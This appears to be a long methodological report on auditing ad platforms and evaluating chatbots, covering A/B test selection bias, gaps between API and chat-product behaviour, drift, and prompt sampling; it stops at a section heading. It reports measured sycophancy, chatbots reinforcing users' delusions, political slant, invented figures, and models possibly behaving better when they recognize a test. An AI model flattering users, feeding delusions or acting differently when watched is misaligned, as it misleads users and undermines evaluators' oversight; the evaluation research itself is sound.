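An ad for lumber jobs may reach more men than women because more men are qualified for them. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) controlled for qualifications by pairing jobs that have similar requirements but different workforces. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If the two ads run at the same time for the same audience, differences in qualifications cannot explain why one reaches more women.

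The audit covered three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn, with three audiences each. All nine comparisons on Facebook showed a significant skew that matched the existing workforce, but only one of the nine on LinkedIn showed a significant skew. If LinkedIn had no skew, nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time.

However, the LinkedIn results do not rule out a moderate skew. In one run, women accounted for 49% of the Domino's ad views and 54% of the Instacart ad views for which the researchers could infer gender. Even if every view was independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points.

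Imana and colleagues first ran the Facebook ads with the objective of finding people likely to apply, then repeated them with the objective of reaching as many people as possible. The gender gap shrank for all three pairs but remained significant in at least two of three runs for each pair.

### Why an A/B test can favor the worse ad

These audits measured who received an ad. Marketers more often want to know which of two ads works better, and platforms offer A/B tests for this purpose. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains that the results can mislead because of what it calls divergent delivery. The platform randomly divides the audience into people who may see ad A and people who may see ad B, then selects within each half the people it expects to respond to that ad. The people who actually see ad A may therefore differ from those who see ad B, even though the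 two halves are comparable.

It can even reverse the result. In an example from the paper, the audience contains two types of people, Poets and Quants. The figures in the table are extra sales per 1,000 viewers.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Extra sales among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of viewers who are Quants | 42% | 74% |
| Result of the A/B test | 20 | 24 |
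| Result if 57% of both audiences were Quants | 23 | 20 |

Ad A works better for both types. But Quants buy more after seeing either ad, and the platform shows ad B mostly to Quants:

Ad A: 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31 ≈ 20

Ad B: 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29 ≈ 24

The difference of −3.6 (before rounding) has two parts. If ad B had reached the same mix of people as ad A, it would have scored 16.8, so ad A's content produces 3.2 more sales for that mix. Ad B's more responsive audience adds 6.7 to its score, which outweighs the advantage of ad A's content. An advertiser who could see each person's type could make this correction, but platforms select people using private data and report results only for broad groups.

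Adding a control group for each ad does not solve the problem. If the platform withholds each ad from a random share of the people it selected for that ad, the advertiser gets a valid estimate of the ad's effect on those people. In this sense 20 and 24 are both correct, but they apply to different groups of people.

Braun and Schwartz found divergent delivery when they tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook. Women made up 52.2% of the people Facebook selected for ads about a domestic violence unit and 47.4% for ads about patrol officers. That difference is small, but Facebook could also have selected people by characteristics other than gender.

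Whether this is a problem depends on the estimand. A company that wants to know which ad will sell more on Facebook should include Facebook's selection of viewers, because the same selection will operate after the test. In the example, that company should choose ad B if Facebook keeps selecting viewers in the same way, while a company choosing a message to print on a poster should choose ad A.

Researchers have often missed this distinction. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used the platforms' testing tools. Most of the studies were wrongly presented as randomized experiments, and most of their findings were wrongly described as causal. The problem had not become noticeably less common over time.

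### How common is the imbalance?

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) used data that outside researchers lack. Four of its five authors work for Meta, Facebook's parent company. The study compared the people who saw each ad in 181,890 A/B tests, using up to 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers from the profiles that Meta uses to rank ads.

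In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Chance may have produced some of these gaps in small tests, but 25% of the comparisons were statistically significant, compared with the 5% that chance alone would produce. In 3,204 "Lift" tests, which compare people eligible to see an ad with a random control group, only 0.16% of differences exceeded the threshold.

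Many advertisers deliberately used different audiences or budgets for their two ads, so the 22% does not measure the effect of content alone. Among tests whose two ads had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding, 32% of comparisons showed a significant imbalance when advertisers asked for sales or similar actions, compared with 18% when they asked only for awareness. The awareness rate was lower even though those tests had about five times as many views on average and could therefore detect smaller differences.

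The researchers then kept only awareness tests with a single still image per ad and almost no repeat views. Only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and these showed no evidence of imbalance. The researchers found another 17 in two years of older data, with similar results. Burtch and colleagues show that careful settings can reduce divergent delivery, but advertisers rarely use them. The main analysis measures differences between audiences, not the resulting error in the estimated effects of ads. That error could be small if the audiences differ in characteristics that have little to do with how people respond.

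### What carries over to chatbots

The percentages from the ad audits are no guide to the size of any effect in a chatbot, because a chatbot's answers are not allocated by auction. Competitors' budgets do not affect which answer a person gets, test accounts do not compete for a limited supply of answers, and an evaluator who sends a prompt gets a reply without having to win a slot.

The selection problem does carry over, because the content of a message and the user's subscription can affect which model answers. If an evaluator compares two models using logs of real conversations, one model's conversations may show more emotional dependence simply because it received more messages from distressed people. This is the same problem as in Poets and Quants, but here the company or the users decide who gets which model.

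Randomly assigning people to models makes the groups comparable only until the first answer, which affects who continues and what they ask next. Suppose an evaluator assigns 1,000 people to each of two models, and half of each group wants advice and half wants facts. Both models flatter 10% of advice seekers and 2% of fact seekers at every turn. The first model's opening answers keep all 500 advice seekers but only 100 fact seekers, while the second model's keep only 100 advice seekers but all 500 fact seekers.

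On the second turn, the first model flatters (50 + 2)/600 = 8.7% of the remaining people and the second flatters (10 + 10)/600 = 3.3%, even though the two models treat each kind of person identically. The evaluator can instead divide by everyone originally assigned, which gives 5.2% and 2.0%. This comparison is valid because it keeps the random groups intact, but it measures how much flattery each product delivers on the second turn, including the effect of who stays. To compare how the models respond to the same second message, the evaluator has to give both the same conversation up to that point.

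## Do results from an API hold for the chat product, and for how long?

The easiest way to give two models the same conversation is to send it through the API, where the evaluator writes nearly the whole input. Most researchers work this way because it is cheap and easy to automate. But people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini reach the model through a chat interface that adds a system prompt, routing and other layers. API results apply to these users only if those layers have little effect on the behavior being tested.

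### Seven systems on two surfaces

Jennifer Wang and colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini between March and May 2026. They used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Six cover general knowledge and reasoning, and the other three cover social bias, specialist facts and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They asked each question five times on each surface.

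The researchers turned off memory and tools where possible and created new accounts with the same subscription within each company. They couldn't turn off web search in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the API and the chat product, by asking it not to search. Before each question, their software waited until every session had the right model selected and an empty chat open, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds. An update was therefore unlikely to occur between an API answer and the matching chat answer.

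All seven systems were more accurate through the API than in chat, by between 1.9 and 4.6 percentage points. The average difference was 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Test-retest agreement was 96.9% through the API, 2.1 points higher than in chat.

The gap was much wider on the sycophancy test, which uses 100 pairs of posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each pair, the forum's readers sided with the writer of the original post, and the second post reverses the story so that the writer is at fault. A system counts as sycophantic if it sides with the writer both times. The systems did so on 20.9% of pairs through the API and 32.8% in chat, so an API study would have underestimated sycophancy in chat by more than a third. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 27% through the API and 56% in chat. GPT 5.3 Instant's rate was slightly lower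 in chat, at 29% compared with 32%, which could be chance.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues compare the gap between API and chat scores to the difference between two model versions. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower on average in chat than through the API, while GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by 4.5 points through the API. The 4.5 points are the average size of the differences, regardless of direction. GPT 5.4 Instant scored 1.3 points lower overall than GPT 5.3 Instant, so the 4.5 points don't measure what a user would lose by going back a version.

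The systems also ranked differently on the API and the chat product. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they match and around 0 means they are unrelated, averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It ranged from 0.07 on school math to 0.96 on specialist facts. In math, all seven API scores lay between 97.9% and 99.1%, so a second set of API runs might also have produced a different ranking. On specialist facts, the API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, and the two rankings were almost the same. The average correlation is therefore low partly because some benchmarks are too easy to reveal differences between the systems.

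On a common-sense test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in chat, but this 19-point gap is less certain than it looks. Its standard error is 1.6 points when calculated from the individual answers and 4.9 when calculated from the five runs. The run-based figure would have been about 1.4 if the runs had differed only through chance on individual questions, so something seems to have affected whole runs. With only five runs, the 95% interval for the gap is about 5 to 33 points.

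A hidden experiment could have this effect, because the runs rotated among accounts that OpenAI may have treated differently. The researchers found no significant differences between accounts on the bias test, but they did not include GPT 5.4 Thinking in that check.

### Which API settings help?

If the system prompt caused the gap, an evaluator could add it to the API request. Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried this for five systems, using prompts that people had circulated online and that may have been incomplete or out of date. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the 94.8% in chat. The average size of the accuracy gap did not shrink significantly. Their scores on the sycophancy test give these rates:

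| Sycophancy rate | API | API with system prompt | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32% | 44% | 29% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15% | 27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 44% | 33% |

The added prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its chat result, but it moved Gemini past its chat result and Claude Opus further from its own. The averages over the five systems were nearly equal, at 30.1% with the prompt and 30.5% in chat, so an evaluator who checked only the average would miss the 20-point error for Claude Opus.

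The researchers also varied temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely ones. Neither changed accuracy significantly for any of four models. Changing how long the models could reason had a significant effect in one of eight comparisons. These experiments used the bias test and a sentence-completion test, where the gaps were modest, so they don't show whether the same settings affect sycophancy.

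Changing settings cannot make the API match the chat product if the two run different models. Companies generally do not reveal which checkpoint (saved version of a model) produced a chat answer. Jennifer Wang and colleagues matched each chat product to the closest API name in the public documentation but could not confirm that the checkpoints were identical. The 3.4 points therefore measure the difference between a product and its nearest API equivalent, whatever the cause.

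### Gaps that change direction

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found signs that measuring the gap between the API and the chat product once and correcting for it afterward would fail. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both, in conversations that began with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or speculative ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was willing to follow the chatbot into delusion. They ran each of 14 opening messages once per model through the API and once through the chat product, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

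Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two of them graded each reply for harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful | 12.7 (1.5) | 7.4 (1.3) |
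| GPT-4o, protective | 0.3 (0.1) | 2.4 (0.7) |
| GPT-5, harmful | 2.0 (0.7) | 2.3 (0.4) |
| GPT-5, protective | 5.1 (0.8) | 3.2 (0.7) |

GPT-4o behaved worse through the API and GPT-5 behaved worse in chat, but the evidence for the GPT-4o gap is much stronger. If the conversations are independent, the difference in harmful behavior is 2.7 standard errors for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5. The difference in GPT-5's protective behavior is 1.8 standard errors, which is within the range that chance often produces. The sample size for each number in the table is 14 independent conversations, not 280 graded turns. The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 for the harmful and protective totals. Pairing conversations that shared an opening message might have given a more precise comparison.

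GPT-4o's gap also depended on the length of the conversation. From the start, it reinforced delusions and escalated much more through the API than in the chat product, but the results had converged after about 15 turns. The simulated user responded to each reply, so the user messages in the API and chat conversations differed after the first turn.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, provide firmer evidence that a gap between chat and API results can reverse from one model to another. They put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, three times through the chat product and three times through the API. With GPT-5.3, 76% of chat answers included a request for more information, compared with 54% of API answers. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% for chat and 77% for the API. The differences in reading difficulty and formatting density also reversed.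 Only GPT-5.4 ran with web search and extended reasoning, so the reversal may not be due to the model version alone.

Medical content differed less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question, then compared the lists using the Jaccard index. For GPT-5.3, the index averaged 0.62 between surfaces and 0.65 between repeated runs on one surface, the noise floor. They found no significant difference in the levels of care that the answers mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency department. An API study of these questions would have represented the medical content fairly well, but not how the chatbot deals with the patient.

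### Which sources do shoppers see?

Web search adds another source of variation, because the chat product and the API may retrieve different pages. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 requests for product advice from public chat collections and submitted each one three times to ChatGPT and Gemini without logging in. Their software sent the same request to the API within 0.28 seconds of capturing each answer.

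In 60.9% of ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of Gemini pairs, the chat answer and the API answer had no source website in common. These percentages are hard to interpret alone. Chat answers with sources displayed a median of three websites, and two lists that short can easily share nothing even when both come from the same surface. The average overlap can be compared with a noise floor:

| Average overlap in source websites | ChatGPT | Gemini |
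|---|---|---|
| Chat and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Two chat runs | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| Two API runs | 37.9% | 43.0% |

The chat and API surfaces differed by more than repetition alone would explain. Repeated runs were typically about two hours apart, while the chat and API requests were almost simultaneous. Any changes in search results during those hours would therefore inflate the noise floor and make the effect of the surface look too small.

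The kinds of websites also differed. Gemini was 44 percentage points more likely to display YouTube as a source through the API, and ChatGPT's API displayed manufacturers more often than its chat interface did. An API audit could therefore misrepresent which sources shoppers see. It could still be right about which phone the chatbot recommends, because different websites can support the same choice. As in the other comparisons, the researchers could not verify that the API and the chat interface used the same model. When asked, ChatGPT gave the name of the model they used in the API, but a chatbot's answer to that question is weak evidence.

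*ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025) found a similar difference in news sources between ChatGPT's web interface and the API. Public broadcasters made up 34.6% of the sources in the web interface and 12.2% through the API, according to The Decoder.

### How long does a finding last?

Even a result from the right interface can go out of date without notice. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results with runs from mid-August that used the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behavior. By October, protective behavior was clearly more common, although the requests went to an API endpoint with the same name.

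The comparison is between two rounds of testing, and a language model did the grading, so a change in procedure could explain part of the reversal. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, which makes a general change in the simulated user or the grader less likely. Each round had 14 conversations, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The endpoint's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, also helps explain the result. OpenAI describes it as pointing to whatever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind the name is meant to change. Other API names include a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, and refer to one published version. A dated name makes an experiment easier to repeat, but ChatGPT may have since switched to another version. An evaluator should record the exact name and the date of every call.

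Chen, Zaharia and Zou raised this problem in their 2023 paper *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, which Kirgis and colleagues cite for the point that a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same.

Routing and experiments can change what users receive even when no model changes. Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that ChatGPT's router for sensitive messages operates for GPT-4o queries sent through the API. If a company A/B tests a new feature on a random 10% of accounts, an evaluator with three accounts has a 73% chance (0.9³) of missing it entirely, no matter how many prompts they send. With 22 accounts, the chance falls to about 10%.

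Audits of social media can be hard to replicate years later. Boeker and Urman audited TikTok with automated accounts and found that following a creator influenced its recommendations most. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated the work more than three and a half years later and found that time spent watching a video mattered most. The feeds of two identically treated accounts were about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the original audit, so a difference that once exceeded the noise between identical accounts might no longer do so.

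But the method had changed too, because Mosnar and colleagues had to rewrite the software, replace outdated topics and correct some of the viewing times. The account data they later requested from TikTok contained nearly complete viewing histories, though for most accounts it lacked the likes and follows that the software had made. Following may have seemed to have little effect because TikTok's recommendation system never received the follows. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on the replication and still could not separate the effects of changes in the platform from those of changes in the method.

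### Measuring a product that changes

Sending requests to the API and the chat product at the same time, as in the synchronized design of the search-engine audits, removes any drift that the two share from the comparison. If an evaluator tests the API in March and the chat product in May, the observed difference includes two months of drift as well as the gap between the two. Even with synchronized requests, an update that reaches chat first can change the gap, and the results should reflect that change if the evaluator wants to know what users receive that day.

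Synchronization reveals nothing about change over time. For that, an evaluator needs a repeated design, which measures the same prompts in several rounds, or waves. Suppose each wave has n prompts, the results have variance σ² in both waves, and ρ is the correlation between a prompt's results in one wave and the next. The variance of the estimated change is

Var(change) = (2σ²/n) × (1 − ρ)

With 400 prompts and a behavior that occurs in 10% of answers, σ² is 0.09. If the evaluator draws new prompts for each wave, ρ is zero and the standard error of the change is 2.1 percentage points. If the evaluator keeps the same prompts and ρ is 0.75, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. Reaching that precision with new prompts would take four times as many in each wave.

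Fixed prompts become less representative as people's questions change, and a developer may train a later model on them. A rotating design replaces some of the prompts in each wave. If a share s of the prompts stays from one wave to the next, the variance of the difference between the two waves becomes (2σ²/n) × (1 − sρ). Replacing 100 of the 400 prompts each month gives s = 0.75 and a standard error of 1.4 points in this example. Each prompt is dropped after four months, which keeps the set current, and the 300 prompts that remain each month allow a direct comparison with the month before.

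The method will also change, as it did in the TikTok audits. Using the old and new versions together for one wave shows how much of any difference comes from the method. Saving the full answers lets the evaluator grade old ones again with a new grader. Including an open-weight model, whose files the evaluator can download and keep, also helps. If its score changes while its files and settings stay the same, the cause is probably the simulated user, the grader or some other part of the test.

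Pu and colleagues collected their main data between a documented update and the release of the next model family, so announced changes did not affect it. Detecting unannounced changes requires more frequent waves of data collection. Jennifer Wang and colleagues found that the hour and day of the week explained almost none of the variation in correctness, so a similar study could run each wave at a convenient hour. Their finding covers only short collection periods, so correctness could still drift over months.

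### When an API study is the right choice

Some questions are about the model, not the chat product. To find out whether one sentence in a prompt makes a model more sycophantic, an evaluator needs to hold everything else fixed, and an API allows much closer control than a chat interface. The chat product is also not the subject when a developer compares two dated versions of a model, or when a company builds its own software on the API. That company's product is the API combined with its own system prompt and tools.

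An API can also show steps that the chat interface hides. In the product audit, ChatGPT's API listed an average of 37 web pages that its search had returned, about three of which were cited. A researcher studying how the model selects sources needs both the returned pages and the cited ones.

Repeated chat tests are also hard to run at full scale. Jennifer Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 chat queries in three hours and cut six benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858 to make repeated tests feasible. Websites' terms of service may forbid automated queries.

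An evaluator can estimate the rate for the chat product by combining a large set of API results with a smaller set of chat results. Suppose a system is sycophantic on 20% of 10,000 prompts through the API. On a random 500 of these prompts, the rate is 33% in chat and 21% through the API. Adding the 12-point difference to the 20% gives an estimate of 32% for chat. If the variance is similar in chat and through the API, this simple correction improves on the 500 chat answers alone only when the two sets of results have a correlation above 0.5 across prompts.

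A correction for the difference between API and chat results applies only to the model version and behavior for which it was measured. In the health study, GPT-5.3's responses included requests for more information 22 percentage points more often in chat than through the API. Adding those 22 points to GPT-5.4's API result would have predicted a chat rate of 99%, but the actual rate was 52%.

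## Which prompts stand for what people ask?

Even when an evaluation tests the right product on the right day, the measured rate depends on the mix of prompts. Choosing a realistic mix requires some knowledge of what people ask.

### What the prompts should cover

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages. In about a year, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%.

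Other products have a different mix of topics from ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic classify conversations differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but an evaluator who applied ChatGPT's topic shares to Claude would give coding far too little weight.

What people ask also changes with the day of the week and the time of year. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from one working week in May would miss both increases.

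Language matters too, because people who mainly use a language other than English now make up more than half of ChatGPT's active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In India, 89% of conversations that asked for a task were in English, compared with 69% of those in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections. These percentages are approximate because the language detector often misidentifies Hindi typed in Latin letters. Still, an English-only test would probably leave out a larger share of emotional conversations than of practical ones.

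One of the researchers also read 400 of the expressive conversations. Nearly all contained a request as well, such as a long account of a relationship followed by a question about whether the age gap was acceptable. A test with one set of prompts for emotional support and another for practical tasks would miss this combination.

### Seven sources of prompts

Every source leaves something out, and the omissions often suggest which way a rate will be wrong.

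| Source | Who or what is missing | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Developer logs | Business accounts, minors, people who opt out of model training | Too little weight on business use, and perhaps on private matters |
| Public chat logs | Typical consumers, recent features, toxic conversations | Too much weight on technical requests, too little on harmful ones |
| Recruited users | Many office workers, people unwilling to share their chats | Too little weight on office work and embarrassing topics |
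| Templates from real requests | Follow-up messages, personal context, other kinds of task | Misses failures that build up over a conversation |
| Expert-written questions | Vague, misspelled or confused requests | Too few failures that begin with a confused request, too many of the kind the expert had in mind |
| Model-written prompts | Requests the writing model would not produce | Too little variety, with an error in either direction |
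| Standard benchmarks | Requests with no agreed answer | Too few failures if developers trained on the questions |

Developer logs come closest to real use, but the developer decides which use to count. OpenAI publishes monthly topic shares for ChatGPT under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) says that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use, because they exclude enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex. An earlier version of the methodology, *Download data and methodology*, also excludes people who opted out of sharing messages for model training. If people opt out because they discuss private matters, those matters will get too little weight.

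The same document reports that the 2025 study drew conversations at random and then one message from each, while Signals draws messages directly. Long conversations therefore count for more in Signals, and OpenAI notes that some of the published shares differ as a result.

Outsiders usually use public logs. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the largest public release of WildChat runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and excludes conversations flagged as toxic. Its later months also contain huge spikes of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, apparently from software using the free chatbot as an API, so Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onward. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that about 67% of a random subset of about 100,000 WildChat conversations had two user messages or fewer, and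 3% were a single greeting. They still predicted failure rates in real ChatGPT traffic to within a factor of three or four on average.

LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models, from a research site where visitors picked a model from a list. Some visitors were probably testing the models rather than using them. The release has no dates or user identifiers (*RAW*, 2026), so an evaluator cannot remove old conversations or keep only one per person.

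A third public collection, ShareChat, consists of conversations that people shared by public link. The version that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined has 94,086 conversations from ChatGPT but only 911 from Claude. People are more likely to share an answer that is impressive, funny or alarming, so striking answers are probably more common in ShareChat than in chatbot conversations overall.

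Recruiting users gives the evaluator control over who takes part. If participants write new prompts for the study, they may ask what they think researchers want to see. Donated chat histories avoid this problem because people wrote the messages before they heard of the study. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited participants through a site for paid online piecework. Two-thirds were men, and many were students. Work made up 18.5% of the Indian participants' conversations, compared with 27% in OpenAI's global figures. Participants could also have deleted sensitive chats before exporting the rest.

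An expert can write a prompt about a rare medical emergency that a log of 10,000 chats may not contain, and a benchmark with agreed answers is easy to score. But Sheahan and Carroll warn that hand-written, synthetic and adversarial prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests. The measured failure rate will be too low if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, and too high if the author chose prompts that tend to cause failures. Both can happen in the same test, so it is hard to guess whether the overall rate is too high or too low.

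### Correcting the mix of topics

When the target shares are known, an evaluator can correct an unbalanced set of prompts by dividing it into strata (here, topics) and weighting each one:

rate = Σ W_k p_k

W_k is the share of real use that is about topic k, and p_k is the rate of the behavior among the sampled prompts on that topic.

*How2Everything* (2026) applied OpenAI's classification rules to the public logs and found that data analysis made up 5.2% of WildChat and 1.9% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's own study. Suppose, for example, that a model invents figures in 30% of its answers about data analysis and 1% of its other answers.

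| | Data analysis | Other topics | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of invented figures | 30% | 1% | |
| Share of WildChat | 5.2% | 94.8% | 2.5% |
| Share of ChatGPT | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.1% |

A random sample of WildChat prompts would give a rate more than double what ChatGPT users encounter, because data analysis makes up 5.2% of WildChat prompts but only 0.4% of ChatGPT conversations. To correct this, the evaluator weights each data-analysis prompt by 0.4/5.2, or 0.08, and each other prompt by 99.6/94.8, or 1.05. An evaluator who also wants a reliable figure for each topic can draw the same number of prompts from every topic and weight the topics afterward.

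Reweighting assumes that prompts on the same topic fail equally often in both places. Suppose ChatGPT users see invented figures in 2% of answers on other topics, perhaps because they ask about more recent events. The true overall rate would then be 2.1%. The uncorrected estimate of 2.5% is closer to this than the reweighted estimate of 1.1%, but only because its two errors partly cancel.

Narrower topics make the assumption safer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's "practical guidance" category does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. When they used software to group the conversations without fixed categories, translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2%, and current affairs made up 7.0% in Nigeria. But narrow topics need more prompts, and their target shares are less certain. Signals uses 100,000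 messages a month for the whole world, and OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* cautions that figures for small subsets vary more.

Weighting can't correct for a topic that has no prompts in the sample. Multimedia requests reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). WildChat's last conversations are from nine months before that release. An evaluator has to collect such prompts elsewhere or exclude the topic from the claim.

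### Many topics, many wordings

A topic is what a request is about, and a wording is one way of making it. Sampling many of one does not make up for sampling few of the other. Testing a thousand wordings of a question about abortion reveals little about how a model handles immigration. If each of a thousand topics has only one wording, an odd result on any one topic may come from the wording rather than the topic.

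Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and separators, could shift one Llama 2 model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues then showed that paraphrasing the instructions changed models' scores and ranking. Both studies tested older models on tasks with right answers, so the size of the effect may differ for current chatbots.

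*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models take sides when people ask for help writing about politics. It samples topics and wordings separately. Earlier tests mostly used multiple-choice questions, which users rarely ask, and models often express different views when answering them than in open-ended writing.

The researchers collected 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of real conversations, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They removed non-English messages and clearly irrelevant prompts, then used a classifier to pick out 32,100 messages about political issues. They used software to group similar messages and turned the groups into 212 issues, such as "the legalization of marijuana". Each issue has a neutral version, a positive one (with words such as "being a good idea") and a negative one.

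They took the wordings from 8,700 of these messages that asked for help with writing. Graduate students replaced the issue with a blank and removed anything that took a side, but kept the rest, including spelling mistakes such as "poeem". This produced 3,916 templates. Combining every issue with every version and template gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models on a subset with 1,000 templates, or 636,000 prompts. Every issue appeared in the same 1,000 templates, so differences in how people phrased their prompts could not explain a difference between two issues. Each model took a single stance in at least half of its answers on at least 70% of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and its stance was for or against, rather than neutral, on 111 of those 180. Up to half of the answers on such an issue could still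 take a different stance, so a user with an unusual phrasing may get one.

The models usually followed explicit instructions about which side to take. GPT-4o-mini mostly complied on 79% of issues when asked to write in favor, and on 93% when asked to write against. On 17 of 20 issues with polling data, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. The poll respondents were volunteers on a website, and the researchers caution that 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole.

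The figure of 180 out of 212 counts issues, not requests. The groups behind the issues contained between 15 and 540 messages, but each issue counts once. The researchers removed duplicate templates, so a common phrasing counts as much as one that a single person used. Crossing templates with issues creates some requests that nobody would send, such as a rap about an obscure regulation. These choices suit a comparison between issues, but to estimate how often users receive slanted text, an evaluator would have to weight issues and templates by how often they occur together. Political writing requests made up about 0.5% of the original messages.

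The tests also suggest where an evaluation could collect fewer answers. Röttger and colleagues first collected five answers to each prompt, concluded that this was more than they needed, and collected only one per prompt from each of the last two models. They also found that fewer templates would have given nearly the same result for each issue, but neither finding means that fewer issues would be enough.

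In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to chatbots with memory. They wrote clean conversations for ten invented users, then made versions with omitted details, sudden changes of subject, contradictory preferences, a second language or slang. Another version imitates the writing style of individual WildChat users. All the versions start from the same events, so comparing scores shows how much a model depends on clean input. But contradictory preferences change what the user wants as well as how they say it, so an evaluator should report those results separately.

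### What hard prompts can tell

Realistic prompts are an inefficient way to find serious failures. If a behavior occurs in one answer in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no example, so evaluators often oversample risky conversations. Hard prompts also help when models score almost perfectly on ordinary ones. Developers can also use hard prompts to check whether a known problem has returned.

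But progress on hard prompts can hide a decline elsewhere. Suppose a new model lowers the failure rate on a hard set from 40% to 20% and raises it on ordinary prompts from 0.5% to 0.6%. If requests like those in the hard set make up one message in 10,000, the overall failure rate users encounter rises from about 0.50% to 0.60%.

The two kinds of test may still rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the answers for any misaligned behavior. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. For the 11 models with both scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

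Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the scores may agree because WildChat picks up a general tendency that also governs behavior in high-stakes situations, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures such as made-up facts. Both sets of scores also followed a similar trend across model release dates, which would produce some agreement by itself. Models released in the same month could be harder to rank consistently.

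## How well does replaying past conversations predict behavior after release?

Deployment simulation forecasts how often a new model will give bad answers after release by replaying conversations that users recently had with the previous model, which the developer has and outsiders lack. The new model answers the users' messages, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. The developer can later check the forecast by measuring the rate in real traffic. Williams and colleagues, who tested the method at OpenAI, argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

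### From old conversations to a forecast

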